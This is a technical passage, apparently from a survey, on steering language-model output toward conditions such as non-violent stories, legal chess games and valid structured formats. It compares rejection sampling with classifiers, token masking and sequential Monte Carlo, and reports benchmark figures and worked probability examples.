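Recent evaluations mostly combine violence with other harms, such as hate speech and fraud. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and dedicated guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The table shows the error rates of four general models. The last two columns show the results of applying the earlier calculation to these rates, assuming 5 percent of drafts are harmful.

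| Model used as classifier | Harmless items rejected | Harmful items missed | Draws per accepted text | Harmful share of accepted texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.13 | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 6.7 | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 1.15 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 1.29 | 0.56% |

Llama-3.1-8B would make a poor filter. It misses few harmful texts, but it rejects so many harmless ones that harmful texts still make up 2.6 percent of what remains, about half the original share.

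All four dedicated guards that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent. ShieldGemma's rate is high partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Both miss rates are far higher than the one in Redwood's project, where the classifier was trained for one condition on the same kind of text it had to filter. Hu's benchmarks also include many deliberately difficult items, so the table probably overstates how much harm would get through in ordinary use.

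Most of the models in Hu's comparison are small or old. To check the labels, Hu had two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judge 150 of the items by each benchmark's own policy. They agreed with the existing labels on roughly 94 percent of the items. This suggests that a strong model with a clear definition makes a better checker, though it costs more to run.

Which classifier is best depends on how common harmful content is and how serious each kind of error is. When Hu weighted misses and false alarms equally, OLMo-2-7B was best if at most 5 percent of the content was harmful, because it rarely raises false alarms. That weighting suits a platform that moderates people's posts, where a false alarm silences someone. A story generator can replace a wrongly rejected text with a new one, so it can reject anything the classifier is unsure about, as Redwood's did.

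*LionGuard 2* reports separate F1 scores for violence. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 100. OpenAI's moderation service scored 87.8 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of dangerous user requests, but 39.1 on BeaverTails, which pairs requests with responses. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since *LionGuard 2* translated the categories of each system and benchmark into its own. Calculating the harmful share of accepted texts would also require the two error rates separately, which an F1 score does not provide.

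Checking a text can take little compute compared with writing it. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged an F1 score of 82.0 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the version with 8 billion. Both averages cover all harms and use the better of the strict and lenient settings for each benchmark.

### Stopping a text midway

Once a story contains a violent passage, it will fail the filter however it continues, so the system can stop there and start a new story from the beginning. This can save much of the computation spent on failed drafts. It doesn't change the distribution of accepted texts, because the system would have discarded those stories anyway.

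One version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token as the model writes it. The Qwen Team says this is only modestly less accurate than judging the finished response. Checking so often creates many chances for false alarms. If each of 1,000 checks wrongly raised an alarm with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the filter would stop 63 percent of harmless texts. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests streaming guards with a "debounced" trigger, engineers' term for one that ignores momentary signals.

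Some passages also look violent only until the next sentence. A stabbing may turn out to be a scene on a film set when the director shouts "Cut!". If the definition allows staged violence, discarding the text at the stabbing would reject an acceptable story.

Starting over takes a lot of computation when texts are long. Suppose a story has 1,000 passages, each peaceful with probability 0.99 independently of the others. Only about one story in 23,000 is entirely peaceful. Even if the system starts over as soon as it writes a violent passage, it has to write about 2.3 million passages on average to get one peaceful story, compared with about 1,010 if it redraws only the violent passages.

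Redrawing is also exact in this example, because every passage carries the same risk whatever came before it. In most stories, the risk depends on the earlier text, so redrawing changes the proportions of accepted stories. If the second word of a two-word story is violent and the system redraws only that word, every "Battle" opening eventually gets a peaceful ending. Half of the accepted stories then open with "Battle" instead of a tenth, as with masking. Redrawing also generates more words here, averaging 6.6 per accepted story, compared with four for starting over.

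Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) make the same point about single tokens in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Redrawing a forbidden token until an allowed one comes up gives exactly the same distribution as masking, and it can also lead a text into a dead end. If no word may have more than five letters, a model may write "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then be unable to finish the last word within the limit.

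Redwood's filter also always retried from the end of the three-sentence prompt. That is correct when a user has chosen the prompt, because the prompt is not supposed to change. But if someone used the same filter to write a long story one sentence at a time, each accepted sentence would become part of the next prompt. The system would never discard an opening that made violence likely, so peaceful stories with such openings would be too common.

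## Allowing only valid tokens: legal chess

A single illegal move ruins a chess game, and starting a new game after every mistake wastes all the legal moves before it. Masking avoids this by blocking illegal moves before the model writes them. Chess suits this method better than Jermyn's other two examples because the rules determine which moves are legal at every point. Jermyn conceded that chess was not a great example of what prompts can't do, but even recent models make illegal moves when prompted, and they make many in unfamiliar positions.

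### How a mask works

At each step, an ordinary program called the checker reads the text so far and lists the tokens that keep it valid. The mask removes all other tokens, the model draws one from the list, and the process repeats with the longer text.

Suppose each chess move is one token, and both players have opened by moving the king's pawn two squares. The model gives the knight move Nf3 a probability of 0.60, other legal moves 0.30 in total, and illegal moves 0.10. One illegal move is Rh3, because a pawn blocks the rook. The mask removes the illegal moves and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.90, so Nf3 rises to 0.67.

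*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the checker as a function that returns 1 if some valid text begins with the given partial text, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than checking whether the partial text has already broken a rule, because a partial text can be free of errors and still have no valid ending.

The program needed depends on the condition. A simple pattern needs only a finite automaton, a diagram with a limited number of states, each with a list of the characters that may come next. Checking that a date has the form 2026-10-07 takes eleven states, one for each number of characters written so far, from zero to ten. JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, allows records inside records to any depth, so the checker must also keep track of which brackets are open. A parser does this by following a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without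 Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which takes the grammar and the partial text and returns the allowed next tokens. The method works with any left-to-right model if the user can access the next-token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not offer at the time.

A model's tokens don't always match the symbols of a grammar. For example, one token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. A checker that accepts one symbol at a time would block that token and force the model to write the same text with an unusual sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. Masking doesn't have to slow generation. In tests by *The Parser Already Knows*, a model took 2.97 seconds per output with a grammar mask and 3.40 seconds without one.

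An automaton for chess would need a separate state for almost every position, and Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10⁴³ of them. A program that tracks the board needs to store only the current position. It starts from the initial position, plays through the moves in the text, and works out which moves are legal next. It must check the whole board, since a knight move that follows the piece's usual pattern is still illegal if it exposes the player's own king to attack.

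The program then has to translate the legal moves into tokens, which is easiest in UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation. UCI gives a move's starting and ending squares, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a model on this notation with one token per square. A mask for their model would act twice per ordinary move. On the first move of a game, it would allow ten starting squares, those of White's eight pawns and two knights, and then the two squares the chosen piece can reach.

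### A legal game, and a text that contains one

A legal game starts from the standard position, each move is legal in the position the earlier moves produced, and no move follows the end of the game. Players may resign or agree to a draw, so the record of a legal game can stop after any move.

If the text only has to be a legal chess game, the mask always leaves the model a valid way to continue until the game ends. A position with no legal move is either checkmate or stalemate, and both end the game, so every unfinished position has at least one legal move. The checker therefore only needs to look one move ahead. This isn't guaranteed under the limit of five letters per word, where a model could get stuck after "mortg".

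Small additions to the condition can remove the guarantee. If White has to win by checkmate, a series of legal moves can leave White with only a king, which cannot give checkmate. If White has to checkmate by move 40, the checker has to check at every step whether that is still possible, which can mean searching an enormous number of continuations.

Jermyn's condition was that the text *contain* a valid game, and masking handles this badly. Almost any beginning of a text can still be followed by a game, so the checker blocks nothing until the text is nearly out of room, and then it has to force a complete game into the remaining space. If the game has to end in checkmate, the last game that fits is the shortest possible one, in which Black gives checkmate on the second move. Every text would meet the condition, but many would be forum arguments or short stories that break off for four half-moves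 (single turns by one player) of bad chess. Kim and colleagues' experiment with forcing "amazing" into the last position had the same flaw.

### How small error rates add up

A game in which each player moves 40 times has 80 half-moves, and all of them must be legal. If each is illegal with probability e, independently of the others, the whole game is legal with probability (1 − e)⁸⁰.

| Illegal moves per half-move | Games with no illegal move |
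| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |

At an error rate of 1 percent, rejection sampling still takes little compute, because a user has to generate only 2.2 games on average to get a legal one. At 5 percent, the average rises to about 60 games.

Real errors cluster in difficult positions, so the share of fully legal games is higher than in the table. If half of all games had no risk of an illegal move and the other half had a 2 percent risk per half-move, the average error rate would still be 1 percent, but 60 percent of games would be fully legal.

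### Learning the rules from game records

Toshniwal and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the rules of chess without seeing a board. They trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on the moves of 200,000 games. To test it, they gave it the beginning of a game it had not seen and the starting square of the next move, then checked whether its most probable ending square was legal. It was legal 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent when the model was trained on only 15,000 games.

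The model was less reliable when the researchers chose a different piece from the one the player had moved, picking a legal square 91.9 percent of the time. This is probably because the training games contain mostly sensible moves, and such a piece may have no sensible move. Access to the game's full history also mattered. A version trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent when it could use only the latest 50 tokens.

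If every half-move had the 2.3 percent chance of being illegal found in the main test, about 16 percent of games with 80 half-moves would be fully legal. This estimate is rough because the test left out pawns, supplied the starting square, and always took the most probable answer.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, describes a prompt that got better chess from ChatGPT-3.5 than most users saw. The prompt told the model to play as a grandmaster and gave it the full record of the game before each of its moves. The model then played legally for about 20 to 30 moves. In an ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. The post covers only a handful of games, so it shows that the model has the ability but doesn't measure an error rate. A later correction adds that another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct,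 played consistently legal moves when prompted correctly.

One reader asked whether the prompt could forbid illegal moves. Another was 85 percent confident that this would not work, because the model had trouble keeping track of the board. The failures in the post fit this explanation. On move 33 of one game, the model tried to capture its own queen, and asking again did not help.

### Illegal moves by recent models

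Results for newer models depend heavily on how a test presents the position and whether it lists the legal moves. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) did not list the legal moves and gave models only one attempt. They described each position in FEN, a notation that records where every piece stands, and judged the answer in standard algebraic notation, which writes a bishop's move to b5 as Bb5. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Both models in the table used their lowest reasoning settings.

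| Model | Well-known openings | After 20 random half-moves | Pieces placed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% illegal | 8.2% illegal | 51.6% illegal |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% illegal | 17.0% illegal | 72.0% illegal |

Averaged over all positions, GPT-3.5 made illegal moves 74.7 percent of the time, GPT-4o 41.5 percent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 33.8 percent. These figures count incorrectly written moves as illegal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 14.4 percent of its moves incorrectly, which accounts for nearly half of its failures, so its scores partly reflect trouble with notation.

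The rules are the same in all three kinds of position, so Pleiss and colleagues take the rising error rate as evidence that the models depend on familiar patterns. Real games fall between the extremes. If the error rates for well-known openings held for 80 half-moves, Gemini 3 Flash would complete 85 percent of its games without an illegal move and Claude Opus 4.6 about 17 percent, but most games leave well-known positions long before then.

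With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made fewer illegal moves in all three groups, but it used about 3,400 tokens per position in the openings and 17,000 in the random placements. At 3,400 tokens per position, a game of 80 half-moves would take over 270,000 tokens.

A model writing out a game also has to work out the position from the moves, because it sees nothing else. *ChessQA* (2025) reports that a benchmark called PGN2FEN tests this conversion and reveals failures on long sequences of moves.

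Listing the legal moves in the prompt makes illegal moves much less common. In *ChessArena* (2025), the model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves in 0.3 percent of its answers with a list and 8.7 percent without one. For Qwen3-8B-Chess, a much smaller model, the rates were 0.2 and 30.7 percent. Even with a list, GPT-4.1 made illegal moves in 1.6 to 3.7 percent of its answers. Unreadable answers lower these rates because they are not counted as illegal moves. Without a list, OpenAI's o3 made illegal moves in only 1.6 percent of its answers, but 51.1 percent of its answers were unreadable. Among the readable ones, 3.3 percent were illegal.

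In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played in UCI notation against an opponent that moved at random. They could request the board or a list of legal moves, and they had three attempts at each step to give a valid response. Models without special training in reasoning still lost 71.9 percent of their games by failing to follow the instructions. Reasoning models lost 24.4 percent this way, and o3 with medium effort lost none. These failures include malformed requests as well as illegal moves.

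Removing the option to request a list had mixed effects. Kolasani and colleagues scored results from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning equal wins and losses. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7 to 36.7, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7. Each setting had only 30 games, so o4-mini's improvement may be due to chance.

Retries help less than they would if failures were independent, because a model that has lost track of a piece may repeat the same mistake on its next attempt, as happened with ChatGPT's captured queen. If each attempt failed independently with probability 0.1, three attempts would all fail only one time in a thousand.

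### What the mask guarantees

With a correct checker, every masked game is legal, however weak the model is, but the mask guarantees only legality. If a model puts 99 percent of its probability on an illegal queen move, masking scales up the probabilities it gave to the legal moves, which may have little to do with how good those moves are.

Pleiss and colleagues compared the models with a program that chose legal moves at random. When they counted only legal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost only about a quarter as much per move as the random program in well-known openings. In positions with randomly placed pieces, it did no better than the random program, so a mask would make its moves there legal but not sensible.

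Masking generally helps weaker models most. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that, when the mask's rules matched what the task required, masking helped the small model Gemma-2-2B write code more than it helped the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Why masked games have the wrong proportions

The exact conditional distribution gives more weight to positions from which the model was likely to stay legal without masking. Suppose a model chooses equally often between a quiet opening, after which 0.1 percent of its moves are illegal, and a wild one, after which 2 percent are. Over the next 80 half-moves, 92 percent of the quiet games stay legal, compared with 20 percent of the wild ones. Quiet games therefore make up 82 percent of the exact conditional distribution. With masking they make up only 50 percent, because both openings are legal.

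Game length has a similar effect. If 1 percent of half-moves are illegal, a game of 20 half-moves is 2.7 times as likely to stay legal as one of 120, so the exact conditional distribution contains more short games than masking produces. Masking would match that distribution if all games had the same length and every half-move had the same error rate.

The acceptance rate Z limits the distortion. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid text, because each step divides by a number no greater than one. The exact conditional distribution doesn't lower it either, because it divides by Z. The original probabilities of the valid texts add up to Z, so the two distributions overlap by at least Z, and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − Z.

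Masking is thus within 0.08 of the exact conditional distribution for a model that completes 92 percent of its games legally, and within 0.55 for one that completes 45 percent. A prompt that makes illegal moves rarer also lowers this limit, with the distance measured from the prompted model's own exact conditional distribution.

Someone who wants realistic chess may prefer the masked games. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often people play each move, except that it gives some probability to illegal moves, and more in strange positions. Removing that probability and rescaling at every step restores the human frequencies. The exact conditional distribution makes long games and strange positions rarer than they are in human play, because the model has more chances to make an illegal move in a long game and is more likely to make one in a strange position. Violent stories are different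 because a battle story that turns violent is usually what the model learned to write, and its violence is good evidence about what tends to follow such an opening.

### Measured distortion

None of these chess studies measured the distortion, but Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured it for grammars in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, and it complied about 90 percent of the time. They then added a mask that allowed only the 17 strings of the earlier example, where a string starting with 0 must be 00000. The share ending with a 1 fell to 30 percent because the masked model often wrote 00000, which it would almost never have written without the mask.

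They also gave Mistral-7B 30 small programming problems and six tasks in analysing English sentences, and drew 2,000 outputs for each. On one programming problem, masking gave 12 correct answers, while a method that estimates continuation probabilities from earlier outputs gave 1,588. On another, masking gave 363 and the estimation method gave 69. The estimates were still poor there, and masking happened to favour the most probable output. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems, so a distorted distribution does not always mean worse answers.

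*The Parser Already Knows* reports newer measurements on a later version of Mistral-7B. On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the KL divergence of the masked output from the exact conditional distribution averaged 0.16 and ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. On four database queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418.

These figures probably understate the distortion, because the researchers drew 1,000 unmasked outputs and compared the two distributions only on the valid ones. This leaves out any probability that masking shifts to texts the model would hardly ever write. In Park and colleagues' example, 00000 would almost certainly not be among the 1,000 outputs, so the comparison would not detect the problem.

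The test also requires a model that writes valid outputs fairly often, which limits how much a mask can distort the model's output distribution. In Nie and colleagues' bracket test, where valid outputs were extremely rare, the distortion was close to the maximum.

### Why sentiment has no such checker

Park and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any condition if a program can check from the text so far whether the condition can still be met. Positive sentiment depends on readers' opinions, so a program has no rules to apply. An automatic scorer can stand in for readers, but it rates finished text and doesn't list the allowed next tokens.

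A mask would not be useful for controlling sentiment, even if its checker judged sentiment perfectly. Almost any opening can still lead to a text that readers rate as positive, since a sick uncle may recover by the end. The checker would therefore allow nearly every token until the last few sentences and then force a happy ending. Similarly, a mask for non-violence would allow "He raised the knife and brought it down on", because the next words could be "the cake".

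To steer a story from the beginning, the checker would have to estimate the continuation probability, which a mask leaves out.

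## Estimating during generation whether the condition will be met

The continuation probability is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers have developed ways to estimate it while the model generates text. These methods differ mainly in what happens when the estimate is wrong.

### Classifiers for unfinished texts

Two systems from 2021, FUDGE and GeDi, steer a language model with a second trained model. FUDGE uses a classifier trained on the beginnings of texts, each labelled with whether the whole text had the wanted property. During generation, it multiplies the probability of each candidate token by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added, then rescales the results to sum to 1. GeDi uses a small language model trained to write text both with and without the property. It compares how likely each candidate token is in the two kinds of text, then uses Bayes'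 rule to turn the comparison into a probability that the text has the property.

With a perfect classifier, this procedure would produce the exact conditional distribution. A classifier can come close to perfect if it is trained on text generated by the language model it steers. If it is instead trained on film reviews written by people, it learns how people's reviews tend to end, and the model's reviews may end differently after the same opening.

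Both systems write a single text, so a wrong early estimate stays in the result. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) points out that such classifiers also don't guarantee that the finished text meets the condition. A token that the classifier gives a 1 percent chance of success becomes rare but remains possible.

### Several drafts at once

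Sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical method, writes several drafts side by side and shifts effort towards the promising ones. Each draft has a weight, a number that says how much it counts (unrelated to the weights of a neural network). The procedure has four steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, usually under a mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the share of next-token probability that the mask left in place, and by the ratio of the new estimated chance of success to the old one.
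3. Draw a new set of drafts from the current ones, in proportion to their weights, and give the new drafts equal weights. This tends to copy good drafts and drop bad ones.
4. Repeat until every draft is finished, then output one of them, chosen in proportion to the weights.

Suppose five of ten drafts of the two-word stories open with "Battle" and five with "Picnic". If the estimates are correct, each "Battle" draft gets a weight of 0.1 and each "Picnic" draft 0.9. The "Battle" drafts' combined weight is 0.5 out of a total of 5, so the new set contains on average one "Battle" draft and nine "Picnic" drafts. At the second word, the mask leaves 10 percent of the probability after "Battle", while the chance of success rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. These two factors cancel, as they do after "Picnic", so the weights stay equal and one story in ten opens with "Battle", which is the correct share.

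Ten drafts do not always split evenly, so averaged over all possible splits, 11.8 percent of the stories open with "Battle", which is slightly too many. The excess disappears as the number of drafts grows.

If the estimates are reversed, with 0.9 for "Battle" and 0.1 for "Picnic", an even split leads to a new set with an average of nine "Battle" drafts and one "Picnic" draft. The mistake becomes apparent at the second word, where the mask leaves little probability after "Battle" and a lot after "Picnic". Each surviving "Picnic" draft then counts 81 times as much as a "Battle" draft. That would restore the right proportions, but there is a 35 percent chance that no "Picnic" draft has survived. Overall, about 40 percent of the stories open with "Battle". With 100 drafts, starting from an even split, the figure falls to about 11 percent.

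A bad estimate therefore wastes drafts, but enough drafts can make up for it. The exception is an estimate of zero for a draft that could still succeed, because no later factor can restore that draft.

Even a check that detects violence only after it has been written can save a lot of work on a long text. In the earlier example of a story with 1,000 passages, starting over after every violent passage took about 2.3 million passages per peaceful story. Writing ten drafts in parallel, and replacing each violent draft with a copy of a peaceful one, takes about 10,000. But the finished drafts tend to share an opening, since copies of a few early drafts gradually replace the rest. A user who wants ten different stories has to run the procedure several times. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* lists this loss of variety among the method's main weaknesses.

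### From a demonstration to benchmarks

Recent work on hard conditions starts from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023). They asked a LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. A mask alone led to dead ends such as "mortg". Sequential Monte Carlo produced "it will buy $100B in debt per month", followed by two more complete sentences.

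Lew and colleagues used no separate estimate of success here. After "mortg", the model puts nearly all its probability on tokens that would make the word too long. The mask removes those tokens, so the draft's weight drops sharply. This correction comes one step late, but in a long text that is still early enough to save most of the work.

They contrast their method with beam search, which also keeps several drafts but looks for the most probable text. A thorough beam search returned the single word "no". The model gives that answer a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but the probability of longer answers is spread across a huge number of texts, so each one is even less probable.

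For hard conditions, the output distribution approaches the exact conditional distribution as the number of drafts grows. The same method can fill gaps between fixed passages or find a continuation that suits two prompts at once. The paper is a demonstration and reports no benchmark accuracy.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adds checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. A grammar mask handles the part of the condition that is quick to check, and a slower program examines only the tokens chosen for each draft. For Python code, the slower program waits until a draft has a complete statement, then runs the unfinished code and looks for errors.

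They tested the method with ten drafts on four tasks:

- stating a planning problem's goal in a formal language;
- writing Python for data science;
- turning a question into a database query in the language SQL;
- writing the formula of a drug-like molecule.

The Python task used a model with 70 billion weights, and the other tasks used one with 8 billion. The scores below run from 0 to 1. They measure drug-likeness for molecules and accuracy for everything else.

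| Task | Model alone | Mask | Mask, then checks on finished drafts | The same, with corrected weights | Full method with resampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning goals | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Python | 0.21 | – | – | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

(The Python task had no mask, because the model already wrote grammatical code.)

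Resampling helped on every task except database queries. On planning goals, the full method scored 0.42 with ten drafts, while the version without resampling scored 0.39 with 50. With 50 drafts, the full method scored 0.61. On database queries, going from five drafts to 50 barely changed the results.

Two of the checks require material that comes with the benchmark: a correct plan for the planning goals and a test case for the Python programs. A user without such material could not run them. However, resampling with the grammar alone scored 0.40 on planning goals, so the correct plan does not explain most of the gain there.

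Loula and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal. The slow checks took between 0.0003 and 0.031 seconds per token, but this does not include the computation needed to write ten drafts instead of one.

They also estimated how far each method's output was from the exact conditional distribution, using one representative problem per task. Methods that corrected the weights came closer than the uncorrected mask on all four problems. Resampling brought the output closer still on planning goals and Python, but not on the other two. This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that methods closer to the exact distribution also give better answers, although four problems are a small sample.

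The guarantee still holds only as the number of drafts grows without limit. Loula and colleagues note that without resampling, the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one the drafts are sampled from. A divergence of 6 nats requires hundreds of drafts, and 20 nats requires hundreds of millions.

### Checking only a few tokens

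A full mask requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this with adaptive weighted rejection sampling, which draws a token and checks it. If the token fails, the method removes it from the vocabulary for that step and draws again. Like plain redrawing, this gives the same probabilities as a mask, and it usually takes only two or three checks.

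Sequential Monte Carlo also needs the total probability of the tokens that a mask would have kept, which is unknown when most tokens remain unchecked. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until a second token passes. Their estimate is (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number of rejections in both rounds.

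Suppose a single forbidden token has probability 0.4, so the correct share is 0.6. The forbidden token comes up in neither round 36 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. It comes up only in the second round 24 percent of the time, which gives 0.5. It comes up in the first round 40 percent of the time, which gives 0.6/2 = 0.3. The average is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6. Single estimates can be far off, but they are right on average, so the method still approaches the exact conditional distribution as the number of drafts grows.

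Lipkin and colleagues compared five drafts from their method with ten from two alternatives. One generates complete texts and discards those that fail. The other is a version of sequential Monte Carlo that draws tokens without a mask and drops drafts once they break a rule. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, with seconds per problem in brackets.

| Task | One masked draft | Ten finished drafts, filtered | Ten drafts, no mask | Five drafts, new method |
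| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database queries | 0.57 (1.1) | 0.60 (2.8) | 0.60 (2.9) | 0.61 (5.3) |
| JSON records | 0.78 (3.8) | 0.85 (6.2) | 0.87 (6.3) | 0.90 (10.5) |
| Planning goals | 0.18 (0.8) | 0.21 (4.6) | 0.48 (3.2) | 0.53 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 0.57 (0.6) | 0.54 (2.0) | 0.55 (2.0) | 0.57 (1.5) |
| Text patterns | 0.99 (0.1) | 0.78 (0.3) | 0.80 (0.2) | 0.99 (0.4) |

The single masked draft in the first column uses the new way of choosing tokens, but not the weights. On text patterns it took 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.91 for a full mask. The complete method scored at least as high as the alternatives on every task, but it was slower than both on three of the five, despite writing half as many drafts.

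On molecules and text patterns, correcting the proportions did not improve on the score of a single masked draft. The checkers for these tasks allow a partial text only if it can still be completed validly, so the mask never leads to a dead end. For text patterns, the score also measures only whether the text fits the pattern, so it would not reveal wrong proportions.

The method works with any yes-or-no condition that a program can check on partial texts. This could be a chess program or a classifier that checks the story so far for violence, though the classifier's accuracy would then limit the result.

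### Looking ahead with a simpler model

These checks detect only that a draft has already failed or can no longer succeed. Dang and colleagues also predict how the draft will continue, for conditions that a finite automaton can check, such as a fixed data format or a list of required words.

They begin by improving the mask. An ordinary mask for JSON lets a model keep opening brackets because they could always be closed later, so the text may reach the token limit before they are closed. The new mask works backwards from the limit to find which states of the automaton can still reach a valid ending in the tokens that remain. As long as at least one valid text fits within the limit, every output is valid. In a test where models wrote function calls in JSON, 95.4 percent of the outputs were valid with an ordinary mask and 16 drafts, compared with 100 percent with the new mask. The new mask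 doesn't guarantee that the proportions are right, because it still doesn't account for how probable each ending is.

To estimate that probability, Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. The imitation has a limited number of internal states, and each token and each next state depend only on the current state. Because the imitation and the condition both have few states, they can compute the continuation probability exactly for the imitation. They use this probability to choose tokens and, in one version, also to weight the drafts. The imitation writes much worse text than the original, but it only has to predict whether the condition will be met. The weights correct for its mistakes, though the mistakes still affect how many drafts are needed.

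Training the imitation took two to five hours on one graphics processor, including sampling two million texts from the language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 database queries.

| Drafts | Ordinary mask | Mask with token limit | With hidden Markov model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

The hidden Markov model made the answers worse with a single draft, because there was no resampling to correct its mistakes, and with eight drafts it was no better than the improved mask. In the function-calling test, it slowed generation by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, while either mask added about 10 percent to generation time. Four drafts with the hidden Markov model scored lower than eight with the improved mask, and would also take more computing time if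 the slowdown is similar for database queries.

### Writing in a different order

Much of the need to look ahead comes from writing left to right. Diffusion language models start with a text of blanks and fill them in over several passes, not necessarily from the beginning. Suppose such a model wrote the two-word stories and filled in the second word first. A mask would block the violent second words, and the model would then choose a first word to suit the peaceful one already in place. It would choose "Battle" one time in ten, which is exactly the right rate, without having to estimate anything.

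This works because the condition concerns only the word that the model fills in first. A fixed ending would be as easy as a fixed beginning if the model wrote the ending first and its probabilities were consistent across orders of writing, which training achieves only approximately. Non-violence is harder because it concerns the words at every position, and the model cannot fill them all in first.

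### Sentiment and toxicity

To estimate how likely each candidate token is to lead to text with the desired sentiment, one could let the model finish the text many times and average a classifier's scores, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* describes how to make this estimate from one continuation and one run of the classifier.

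For each of the most probable next tokens, a separate model that specialises in filling blanks quickly writes a rough continuation. The same model gives the probability of every alternative token at each position, with the rest of the continuation held fixed. These probabilities describe a neighbourhood of similar texts. The classifier then scores the rough continuation, and its gradient shows how the score would change if the vectors representing the tokens changed slightly. The estimate is

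score of the continuation + gradient · (average vector of the neighbourhood − vector of the continuation).

Suppose the classifier scores the continuation "The film was dull" at 0.1, and only the last word can vary. That word is "dull" with probability 0.25 and "funny" with probability 0.75. If −1 represents "dull" and +1 represents "funny", the average is 0.5, which is 1.5 above the value for "dull". With a gradient of 0.3, the estimated score is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55. If the classifier would score "The film was funny" at 0.9, the true average is 0.70. The estimate is too low because the classifier's score does not rise in a straight line, but it is much closer than the 0.1 from the continuation alone.

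The system multiplies each candidate token's probability by the estimate for that token, then draws the next token from the reweighted candidates. With ten candidates per step, a text of 25 tokens would take 250 rough continuations and 250 classifier runs. The method produces a single draft without later correction, so unlike sequential Monte Carlo, it doesn't approach the exact conditional distribution with more computing time.

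In the toxicity test, Llama-3.2 with 1 billion weights continued 400 prompts, half of them toxic, ten times each. Without control, at least one of the ten continuations was toxic for 37.3 percent of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling reduced this to 2.8 percent, and the new method to 0.3 percent. When the goal was to make the text toxic, the gap was wider, with 62.5 percent for best-of-n and 93.8 percent for the new method. Toxic continuations of harmless prompts are rare, so best-of-n, which picks from finished texts, often has none to choose from.

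In the sentiment test, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews was used to generate positive reviews. The average sentiment score was 57 out of 100 without control, 61 with best-of-n and 93 with the new method. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the least positive of ten reviews. Its table lists 15 for best-of-n and 85 for the new method, but its discussion gives 71 for best-of-n, which would make the new method's advantage much smaller.

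The classifier that steered the model also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from texts that the classifier overrates. As a separate check on quality, the researchers measured how predictable the texts were to a larger model. The non-toxic continuations were about as predictable as those from best-of-n, but the deliberately toxic ones were considerably less predictable. This measure does not cover proportions.

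## Training the condition into the model: positive sentiment

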